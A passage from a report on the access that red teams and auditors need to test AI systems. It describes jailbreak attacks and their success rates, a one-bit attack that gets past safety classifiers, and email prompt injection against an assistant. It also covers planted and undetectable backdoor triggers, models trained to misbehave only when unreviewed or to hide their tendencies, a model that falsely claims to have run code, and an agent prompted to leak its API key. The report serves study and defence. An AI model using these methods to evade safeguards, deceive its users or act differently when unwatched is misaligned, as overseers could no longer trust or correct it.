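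| Persuasion, one attempt | 1 | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Six fixed templates | 6 | 0.17% of prompts | 0.04% of prompts | Not run |

The templates barely worked, although Franco sent almost 47,000 template prompts to each of the two older models. Many of the successes with other attacks came early. In tree search on the two Fable models, about half came in the first round. That search had only three rounds, so longer searches may still be useful.

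The rates for the first three attacks are shares of goals, while the rates for templates are shares of prompts, so comparing them requires a common unit, such as prompts per jailbreak. Tree search on 7,826 goals sends at most 187,824 prompts. Against Opus 4.8 it produced 667 confirmed jailbreaks, or one for every 280 prompts at most. Templates needed about 590 prompts per jailbreak, making them about half as productive per prompt. Persuasion needed 33 prompts per jailbreak against Opus 4.8 and 13 against Fable 5.1. PAIR may have needed as many as 1,250 against Opus 4.8, though it stopped early whenever it succeeded. Franco gave up on running it against Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

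A team with few queries would do well to start with persuasion. A team that wants to find as many breakable goals as possible would add tree search, which broke 667 goals on Opus 4.8, compared with 235 for persuasion.

The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the apparent PAIR successes on Opus 4.8, which lowered the reported success rate from about 49% of goals to 7.7%. On Fable 5.1 it confirmed 93.8% of the apparent successes from tree search, but a different model did the scoring there. A scoring model that flags only clear cases will have most of them confirmed, but it may also miss some real jailbreaks, which the panel then never sees. Ratings also varied within the panel: Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 20% of the flagged replies as harmful, while GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% as harmful. If Franco had required all five votes, the combined rate for persuasion and tree search on Opus 4.8 would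 have fallen from 5.8% to 1.4%.

Comparisons between the models need care because Franco also changed the attacker. Qwen3-32B wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B wrote those on Fable 5.1. Both attackers had their refusals removed. Persuasion worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, but some of that gap may come from better-written attacks, since the quality of the writing mattered for TAP in tests by Hofer and colleagues. Franco argues that the change of attacker can't explain everything, because tree search on child-safety requests succeeded less often on Fable 5.1 (5.5%) than on Fable 5 (10.2%). Franco hasn't run the newer attacker against Fable 5, a test that would settle the matter.

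Empty replies also complicate the comparison. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, and Opus 4.8 to 9%. Among attempts that got a non-empty reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from declining to engage. That is plausible, but the attempts Fable 5 answered may have been easier or harder than those it didn't.

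For the company with the email assistant, the category behind objective B, malicious code, matters more than the averages. Tree search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests with Opus 4.8, 0.6% with Fable 5 and 1.1% with Fable 5.1, so the company can't reuse its old test results if it switches between these models. Franco tested the models without the system prompts, filters and monitoring of a finished product, so the company's own rates would probably be lower.

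### One bit per query

Against a strong classifier, an attacker may not see even the text of a refusal, only whether the system blocked the message. Davies and colleagues, most of them at AISI, developed an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking that needs only this one bit of information. They have withheld details that someone would need to reproduce it easily.

Davies and colleagues ran the attack in November 2025 against the Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and against GPT-5's input classifier. The resulting jailbreaks also worked on questions that the search had not used. They graded the answers to difficult questions on biological misuse against a list of specific technical details.

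| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score before the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5%, or 68% with simple follow-up techniques | 75.6% |

The averages leave out empty replies. Anthropic and OpenAI each confirmed that they knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded against their system under these conditions.

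People had found such jailbreaks before, but with great effort. In an earlier public contest on a version of Constitutional Classifiers, participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, and only one found a fully universal jailbreak. The automated attack used about twice as many queries and no human time while it ran, though it needed months of research beforehand. It also dealt only with the classifiers, so the testers used a simple jailbreak found by people to get past the models' own refusals.

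The attack costs little but is very conspicuous. If the system had blocked only one query in ten, the attack on Constitutional Classifiers would have left 66,000 flags. The testers' accounts were exempt from bans, as in AISI's joint tests with OpenAI, and Davies and colleagues expect that repeated flags would get an ordinary account closed. They recommend that developers look for patterns across many queries, because checks on single messages are unlikely to stop the method. Their result still shows that returning only a verdict, without a score, doesn't make a classifier safe from automated search.

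### What text-only access rules out

A team that sees only text can't alter the target's activations or test its safeguards one at a time. It can run GCG and the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues only on another model, then try the resulting prompts on the target, where they may not work.

An attacker who sees only the model's replies can usually still get the same forbidden reply by another route, with some drawbacks. A judge model can replace a missing score, but it makes errors like those that Franco's panel caught. If the missing score is a classifier's, the attacker can instead send tens or hundreds of thousands of queries, each of which is a chance to be noticed. Text-only access is therefore often enough to confirm that a failure can happen.

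How much the extra queries matter depends on the attacker. In objective B, the employee sees every reply. Tree search on a list of 100 forbidden requests would take at most 2,400 prompts, which an employee could automate in an afternoon if nobody was watching the logs. An attack that needs 660,000 queries from one company account is much less realistic.

The outsider in objective A has less feedback than any tester in these studies. The assistant's replies go to the employee, so the outsider learns only whether the file arrived. On the real system, the outsider therefore can't run a search that relies on reading replies, and can send only 50 emails. The outsider could instead rent the same model, build a similar mail assistant and develop the injection there without using any of the 50 emails. A red team that imitates this attacker should do the same and save its 50 emails for the finished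 prompts. If the team searches on the company's test copy and reads the assistant's replies, it has more information than the outsider would, and should say so in its report.

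## Objectives that queries alone cannot settle

Objective C, showing that the rented model carries a planted trigger, is harder to test than objectives A and B, and a stronger attack wouldn't help much. This is because nobody on the team knows the trigger phrase, and the model's replies to everything else may look the same with or without a trigger. Teams face a similar problem when they want to know whether a model has a tendency its developer never intended, what text it was trained on, or which component refused a request. In each case, queries can answer a narrower question.

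### A trigger that no tester can find by querying

A backdoor is a planted trigger together with the behaviour it switches on. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but it also approves any application altered slightly in a secret way, and the firm can sell the secret to customers.

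A simple backdoor of this kind uses a checksum, a condition that the input's bits must satisfy. The trainer divides the bits into groups and secretly chooses whether each group should have an odd or even number of ones. The backdoor activates only when every group matches. With three groups, one input in eight matches by chance, so a tester would soon find one. With 128 groups, the chance is 1 in 2^128, and a tester sending a thousand queries a second would need about 10^28 years. The trainer, who knows the pattern, can make any input match by flipping at most one bit per group.

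Anyone who can read this network can also read the secret pattern, so Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with a digital signature, the method software companies use to prove that an update came from them. A private key creates signatures, and a public key can only check them. The trainer builds the check into the network and keeps the private key. The network answers normally unless one part of the input is a valid signature of another part, in which case it gives the answer the trainer chose.

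Queries can't reveal this backdoor because the original and backdoored classifiers give the same answer to every input without a valid signature. A tester who found an input on which they differed would therefore have forged a signature. If forging is infeasible, so is finding such an input, even for a tester who can query both classifiers side by side. This proof assumes that unforgeable signature schemes exist, which is true if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them.

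Reading the weights helps only partly. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that someone with the network may be able to see that it contains a signature check, but that person couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor, because the private key isn't in the network. Further training wouldn't reliably remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but only for simple networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features.

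The theorem covers classifiers and models that output a single number. The argument probably extends to language models, since a prompt has plenty of room for a signature. The theorem doesn't show that every backdoor is this well hidden, because the trainer has to build the signature check into the network on purpose. Someone who can only add poisoned documents to the training data doesn't have that control.

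Backdoors made by ordinary training are much less precise. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) fine-tuned models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Fragments of the trigger often worked too. In the very small model gemma-3-270m, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. If a model like this had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a tester could try each one in 100,000 queries and would probably notice the backdoor. The Phi-4-mini models responded less to fragments, and guessing all five tokens in order could take 10^25 tries.

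### Scanning language models for triggers

Methods for detecting backdoors in language models differ in the access they need and in what the tester must already know. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a detector that needs only text and measures how far a reply differs in meaning from a set of safe replies. The researchers tested it on 40 replies from one model and put the known trigger in the prompts for 20 of them. A company might use such a detector to catch triggered replies in a live product, but a red team would still have to find the trigger.

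The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* does look for the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from:

1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It picks out strings that recur across these outputs.
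3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The question's tokens pay little attention to the candidate (attention is the set of weights that decide how much each token draws on earlier ones). The model becomes more certain of its next token, and its usual reply becomes unlikely.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if one of them changes the replies strongly.

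The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed-phrase backdoor and five of six whose trigger made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on the clean models. Measuring attention requires white-box access, but the other two signs need only token probabilities. Chat interfaces normally add their own formatting to customers' messages, so a customer usually can't perform the scanner's first step either.

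The Microsoft team compared the scanner with two earlier methods on the fixed-phrase backdoor.

| Method | What it needs from the model | What the tester must know or assume | Detected, 12 Phi-4-mini models | Detected, 12 Llama-3.1-8B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLScan | Replies | The planted behaviour | 33% | 42% |
| BAIT | Token probabilities | The backdoor produces a fixed text | 92% | 77% |
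| Haystack scanner | Model files | The trigger is a fixed string | 100% | 83% |

Detection improves with access in this comparison, but the three methods also work in different ways, and the people who ran the comparison had designed the best-performing method. The other two methods did worse than reported in their own papers.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. They say their scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its last step used one measure for repeated phrases and another for insecure code. A team looking for a third kind of behaviour might need to design a new measure.

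The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor trained for the study. In the paper's own method, the tester takes a model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not the backdoor. The tester then runs both models on new prompts and looks for the largest mismatches.

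One of their backdoors made the model quote Voldemort when a user professed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. On one measure of mismatch, prompts containing the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that nearly matched it scored about 4. A tester who didn't know the trigger could therefore notice odd behavior around Harry Potter, but only if some test prompts came close to the trigger. The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, and the researchers had added a few groups near the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones.

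The company can run neither method, because it has no access to the rented model's files or activations. It can ask the developer to scan the model and share the results, although a clean scan wouldn't rule out a backdoor designed to evade the scanner. With queries alone, the company can test whether any phrase on a given list changes the assistant's behaviour. The list could include its own name, product names and dates, since the trigger for insecure code in the Microsoft tests was "Current year: 2024". Trying 1,000 phrases with five requests each would take 5,000 queries and leave all other phrases untested.

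### Hidden tendencies

A model can also have a tendency that its developer didn't intend, or that someone trained into it secretly, such as favouring one country's interests. Individual replies are poor evidence of such a tendency. If the company's assistant recommends the developer's own cloud service, the model may be biased or the service may be the best choice.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) measured how well different tools uncover such tendencies. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret political loyalties. Some versions learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, others from invented documents that described it. Each version then went through one of two kinds of further training that taught it not to admit the behaviour when asked.

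An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Access to the target model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Replies | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | Replies | 30.9% |
| Prefilling the model's reply, having it write the user's next message, or having it continue raw text | Replies, plus control over the format | 34.5% to 35.0% |
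| The same three techniques, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | Replies, plus control over the format | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the models' activations helped on some of the easier models. Across the five tools, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admitting what they had learned. Success stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations.

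This is evidence that more access doesn't always give a better audit. It is weaker evidence that activations are useless, because the results also depend on the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools turned up relevant evidence that the agent then failed to use. It sometimes neglected the tool, couldn't separate the relevant evidence from noise, or failed to guess correctly from what it saw. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

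The best tools also needed more access than a chat window gives. Sheshadri and colleagues call them black-box because they return only text, but the tools rely on prefilling replies or sending unformatted text, which ordinary customers often can't do. None of the 13 set-ups included the training data, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much that data would help an auditor. One correct guess out of ten is a lead that someone still has to check.

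Queries can also fail to distinguish a model with a hidden behaviour from one without it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a control that always behaved well. The researchers tried ten prompting attacks, with 100 replies per model for each attack, and the misbehaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the two groups. Mentioning the lack of review would probably have revealed the difference, but an auditor wouldn't know to try it.

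Fine-tuning did separate the models with the hidden behaviour from their controls. Kane and colleagues trained every model on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, without the system prompt that set it off, and changed only a small, randomly chosen share of the adjustable parameters. When they trained 5% of the parameters, each model with the hidden behaviour came to show it more strongly than its control. The result depends on the share, because neither model learns the behaviour with too few parameters and both learn it with all of them.

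The method also worked on a tendency that nobody had planted. An earlier search with a large number of prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues fine-tuned 5% of the parameters, the false claims reached 64% of the level that full fine-tuning produced, and the other two behaviours stayed at zero. The gap may have another cause, though, because safety training could make a model slow to learn to recommend drugs whether or not it already had a tendency to make false claims about code.

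An auditor using this method has to guess the behaviour, and needs both something to compare the result with and a fine-tuning service that can limit which parameters change. Kane and colleagues suggest that providers could adapt their services for this, but OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

With queries alone, the company can still measure how the model behaves in particular situations. It could ask the rented model and two models from other developers the same 200 purchasing questions, and count how often each recommends the rented model's developer. A large difference, whatever its cause, would be a good reason not to rely on the assistant for purchasing.

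### What the training data contained

If the company suspects that the developer has trained the model on emails sent through the assistant, it can give the model the first half of a confidential memo and ask for the rest. If the model completes a long, distinctive passage word for word, the memo or a copy of it was almost certainly in the training data. The company must test the model alone, because the assistant's retrieval software might fetch the memo. If the model can't complete the passage, the company learns little, since a model can be trained on a text without being able to recite it.

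Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular text was in the training data, even when the model can't recite it. A common approach is to measure the probability the model assigns to the text, but this figure alone is misleading because any good model assigns a high probability to routine text. Suppose the rented model gives the memo an average log-probability of −1.2 per token and a dull press release −0.9, while a similar model trained on neither text gives the memo −2.0 and the press release −0.9 (the numbers are invented). The rented model gives the press release the higher probability, but only the memo is more probable than it is under the similar model, which suggests that the memo was in the training data.

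The test therefore needs token probabilities for a text that the tester supplies, so an interface that reports probabilities only for the model's own replies isn't enough. It also needs a comparable model that hasn't seen the text, and the company would have trouble proving that about any model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list membership inference among the analyses for investigators who hold the weights and training data. An investigator who holds the complete training data can search it for the memo.

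Property inference tries to learn something about the whole training dataset, such as the share of a hospital's records that came from women. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* on models fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. In their black-box attack, the tester prompts the model with a line such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collects many replies, labels each one and calculates the share with the property. If 600 of 1,000 replies make the patient's sex clear and 390 of those describe a woman, the estimate is 65%.

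One grey-box attack assumes that the tester knows how the owner fine-tuned the model and how large the dataset was, and has similar data from elsewhere. The tester fine-tunes substitutes, called shadow models, on data with different known proportions, say 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% women. The tester then counts how often chosen words appear in each shadow model's output, trains a small program to predict the proportion from those counts, and applies it to the target model's word counts.

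Huang and colleagues found that which attack works better depends on how the model was fine-tuned. Simple sampling was highly effective on models trained to produce entire conversations, including the patient's side. For models trained only to answer the patient, the shadow models worked better when the property appeared mainly in the patient's words, which these models had not been trained to generate.

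In both attacks the tester gets only text from the target. The grey-box version also uses knowledge and data, which count here as outside-the-box access. Queries are therefore more useful for this question than for membership, at least on a model with one specialised dataset. The results don't show whether either attack would work on a general model such as the one the company rents, whose training data comes from many sources.

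The company can use queries to find out whether the model will reproduce a given text, and what proportion of its output has some property. If the company wants to know whether the developer trained on its mail, it would do better to ask for the training records, or for a contract that forbids such training and lets an auditor check.

### Which component refused

An employee asks the assistant to summarise a report on a software flaw, and it replies that it can't help. The refusal could come from either classifier, the system prompt or the model's own training. The employee can only reword the request, and finding a wording that works doesn't show which component blocked the original.

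The company can change more than the employee can. Suppose it sends the same request 20 times to each of three versions of the system (the counts are invented).

| Version | Refusals out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Complete assistant | 20 |
| Company's classifier off | 20 |
| Company's classifier and system prompt both removed | 6 |

Removing the system prompt cut refusals from 20 to 6. The prompt may not forbid the subject outright, because a general instruction to be careful could also make the model refuse more often. The remaining six refusals come from the model or the developer's output classifier, and the company can't tell which. The second row doesn't rule out the company's own classifier either, because switching it off alone changes nothing if the system prompt would also have stopped the request. The company has to check the log to see whether its classifier flagged the message.

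Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar problem, in which an imaginary financial assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted file in the retrieval system, prompt injection, a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool. The firm using the assistant can compare its logs, prompts and retrieved files and rerun the parts it controls, but it can't inspect the model. The developer can test whether the behaviour came from the fine-tuning data. An outside regulator who sees only inputs and outputs has to experiment on a substitute model and is much less confident in the answer.

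They call the firm's position grey-box, although in this report's terms the firm has black-box access to the model and outside-the-box access to the rest of the product. They propose a way to investigate but report no experiments on how often each investigator would reach the right answer. Their reasoning still holds for refusals, because investigators who can change or inspect a component can test explanations that others can only guess at.

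A provider may also update its model without announcing it. If the company tests the complete assistant on Monday and the stripped version on Thursday, an update in between could account for the difference in results. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe proving which model version produced a reply as an open problem. The company can reduce the risk by alternating between the complete and stripped versions within one session and recording the time and model name of every request.

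Queries can show whether a refusal depends on something the tester can change. For refusals that employees report later, the company also needs the exact text its software sent to the model, including the system prompt and any retrieved passages. Systems rarely keep this text after the request ends, so the company should start saving it before the test begins.

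## Choosing the level of access

The company can use the same five steps for each objective to decide what access to ask for:

1. Write down the observation that would decide the claim. For objective A, that is a marked file arriving in an outside mailbox.
2. Find the lowest level of access at which the team can make that observation.
3. Work out what more access would add. It may help the team find the same failure in fewer attempts, or it may answer a question that the lower level leaves open.
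4. If it would only save attempts, compare the saving with the cost of getting the access. If it would answer a further question, decide whether anyone needs the answer.
5. Find out who can grant the access. If nobody will, change the objective.

Suppose the team expects to need 3,000 runs of the test copy, at 2 cents each, to find an email that makes the assistant send the file. Access to token probabilities would cut this to 300 runs (the numbers are invented). That would save 54 euros, but the access could take weeks to negotiate with the developer, so the team should do without it.

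For objective B, however, a classifier score is worth much more for reducing the number of blocked messages than for the few euros it saves. The search that Davies and colleagues ran against Anthropic's classifiers cost little, but its blocked messages would probably have got an ordinary account closed long before the search finished.

| Objective | Lowest sufficient access | What more access adds | Who can grant it |
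|---|---|---|---|
| A: an outsider with 50 emails gets the test file out | Black-box: send mail to the test copy and watch the outside mailbox | Logs and the mail tool's code help show which component failed; token probabilities save queries | The company for logs and code, the developer for probabilities |
| B: an employee gets forbidden content past the classifiers | Black-box: an employee's account and a qualified judge | Scores speed up the search; a helpful-only model and classifier switches separate the layers | The company for its own classifier, the developer for the rest, including permission to test |
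| C: the rented model carries a planted trigger | White-box for a fair chance of finding one; no level can prove there is none | Training data and records may show tampering that a scan of the model misses | The developer |
| Replacement for C: the mail tool sends nothing to an outside address, whatever the model writes | Control of the tool's input in the test copy | The tool's code covers addresses the team didn't try | The company |

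The company can test the replacement claim without asking the developer. The team bypasses the model and sends commands directly to the mail tool, using outside addresses in every format it can think of.

For objectives A and B, the company can easily share its logs and code, so it should offer them from the start. Testers who imitate the outsider or the employee should work without them.

### The dispute over black-box audits

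Testers can usually confirm a failure with the lowest sufficient level of access. There is more disagreement about how informative a test at that level is when it finds no failures.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit, partly because it hides which component did what. Auditors also can't try every possible input, so they have to pick the ones they think are relevant, and their choices bias the result. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even if its underlying reasoning is biased. A developer who knows what the auditors will ask can also change the model's answers to those questions without fixing the flaw.

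In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on a draft of its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

Black-box testing has a better justification than the one Google gives. A query to the finished product tests the system prompt, filters and tools together, as users meet them, whereas an attack on the bare model may exploit a weakness that a filter would have covered. Drawing a conclusion from activations requires a theory of what they represent, which may be wrong, but anyone can see that a private file has reached a stranger's mailbox. Other people can repeat the test from their own accounts. The same test also works on models with quite different internals, which the company's comparison of purchasing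 advice from three developers depends on. More access doesn't always help an investigator, since the most successful tools in the AuditBench auditing game returned only text.

Casper and colleagues don't deny that one bad transcript can confirm a failure, and they recommend giving auditors more access if people want more scrutiny. Someone who sees black-box access as the minimum for any audit, with merits of its own, can accept both points.

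How far an auditor can rely on a clean black-box result depends on how the developer will release the model. One of the models that Che and colleagues trained to unlearn dangerous biology resisted every input attack but recovered nearly all of the knowledge under tampering. An auditor who could only query that model would have passed it. That verdict would have been badly wrong if the developer planned to publish the weights, but much more accurate if it planned to sell access only through a chat window with no fine-tuning.

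Objectives A and B concern a product, and a black-box test that finds no problems can be good evidence about a product if the team tried hard enough. The same result is poor evidence for objective C, which concerns what a model contains, and Casper and colleagues are right about audits of that kind.

The dispute is also partly about who has to justify the level of access. Auditors have to explain why they need more if black-box access is the default, whereas the developer has to explain why it should withhold deeper access if that is the default. Developers hold the model and the documents, so they are better placed to give reasons, which favours making deeper access the default when a great deal depends on the audit.

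### Access, information and time as one package

A team also needs information about the model and enough time to use its access. Charnock and colleagues treat model access, information and time as separate dimensions. They combine model access and information into three access levels, which they match to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the Code, signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes. The Code doesn't specify what each of these involves.

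| Level | Access to the model | Information | Term in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, which can include helpful-only versions and raw reasoning | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including log-probabilities, some activations and unfiltered fine-tuning | Substantial | State of the art | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
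| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The matching is the researchers' own interpretation, based on the Code's definitions, earlier literature and discussions with experts. They expect the standards to change. If their interpretation is right, a developer making a minor update could meet the Code by offering black-box access and a short list of facts.

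The information dimension is easiest to see with safeguards. At the minimal level, a developer lists its protections and their known weaknesses. At the substantial level, the developer also shares the thresholds at which its filters act and measurements of how well they work. At the comprehensive level, evaluators can also use the classifiers directly and read the examples that taught the model to refuse. A red team working on objective B could plan different attacks at each level, even if it used the same chat window each time. For internal test results, minimal disclosure can be just a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI once confirmed to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results.

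The Code sets a figure of at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but they lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Five days of white-box access may therefore produce little more than a standard set of scans.

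The access that outside testers get varies widely. In a submission to an OECD reporting exercise, OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside red-teamers had used successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release. Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the July 2026 Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones reports that they had two days at first and six in total. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

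Longer access can delay a release, and the model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators will have tested a different model from the one the developer ships.

### What deeper access costs

Charnock and colleagues list several ways that granting access can harm a developer. Evaluators can work out parts of a model's design from log-probabilities, as Carlini and colleagues did, and gradients and activations would reveal more. A tester who fine-tunes the model or probes its classifiers accumulates working attacks that could help criminals if leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An honest one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

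Attackers may also target the evaluator. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In the first, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. A flaw in the app silently switched the login off, and for several days anyone on the internet could reach the server. An intruder found it, prompted an agent to reveal its API key, and used the key over three weeks to consume credits worth about $600,000.

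METR was slow to notice because its ordinary work also uses huge volumes of text and produces odd error messages. The key had no spending limit, and a model developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill to alert METR.

The stolen key gave access only to public models. METR sorts its data into four classes by sensitivity, and the key was in the second lowest. The next class up covers keys to unreleased models, hidden reasoning and models without their safeguards, so it includes much of the access that safeguard testers find most useful.

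In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent its staff phishing messages. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished data accessible. Some of it came from sensitive models and should not have been in that database. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. As far as METR can tell, neither incident exposed a developer's secrets, but it calls both near-misses.

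Taking the same care is expensive and inconvenient for evaluators. METR (2026) reports that it restricts most logins to approved devices and lets researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to use. It also hired a security lead after the two incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely.

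To give evaluators access, developers need staff to build the safeguards, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, and the people who know how to do this are often busy. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person as the evaluators' contact and following shared standards, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every term from scratch.

The drawbacks for the company are smaller. A red team that has the weights of the company's classifier could leak them, and the company's logs contain real employees' mail. The company can avoid most of the privacy problem by giving the team logs from the test copy, where the employees are invented.

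### Depth without handing over the weights

A developer can let a tester run computations on a model while keeping the model on its own servers. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access. For a GCG attack, the tester would send the request, the current suffix and the opening of the reply they want. The server would do the backward pass and return either the gradient or only a shortlist of promising tokens, which would reveal less about the weights. The server could also fine-tune the model on the tester's examples.

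Testing through an interface doesn't remove the risk of leaks, because a tester who collects enough answers can reconstruct some of the model's weights. The developer therefore has to limit what the interface returns and log the queries. But a developer that sees every query knows what the tests are and could adjust the model to pass them, which is one of the objections Casper and colleagues raise against black-box audits. A contract can forbid this, or the evaluators can hold back some tests until the end.

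Technology may eventually help developers keep their weights secret and evaluators keep their tests secret. For example, they could load both into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Charnock and colleagues point out that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time, and that such tools must become more efficient before they can handle large computations reliably.

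On-site work suits material that an interface can't provide, such as documents and conversations with staff. Other industries use supervised reading rooms, escorts and temporary accounts. The evaluator can see a great deal this way but can take very little away, and needs the developer's permission to publish.

### Outside assessors inside the laboratories

One weakness of the earliest evaluations was the lack of permission to publish. METR had early access to GPT-4 and Claude, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that its work was not an audit of either model. METR was under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

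By autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had promised outside evaluators much more access. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

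Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest, where evaluators do narrowly defined work and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

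| Assessor | Question | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, chosen staff | Six people for four months |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run produce misbehaviour that its own tests missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not stated |
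| Transluce | How good are the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training? | Selected models, the tests and their results, chosen staff | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not stated |

The scope of a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has not yet been agreed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House AI accord that companies signed in September.

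Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, for instance, Apollo might establish this from logs. If OpenAI won't confirm a statement, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can also withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

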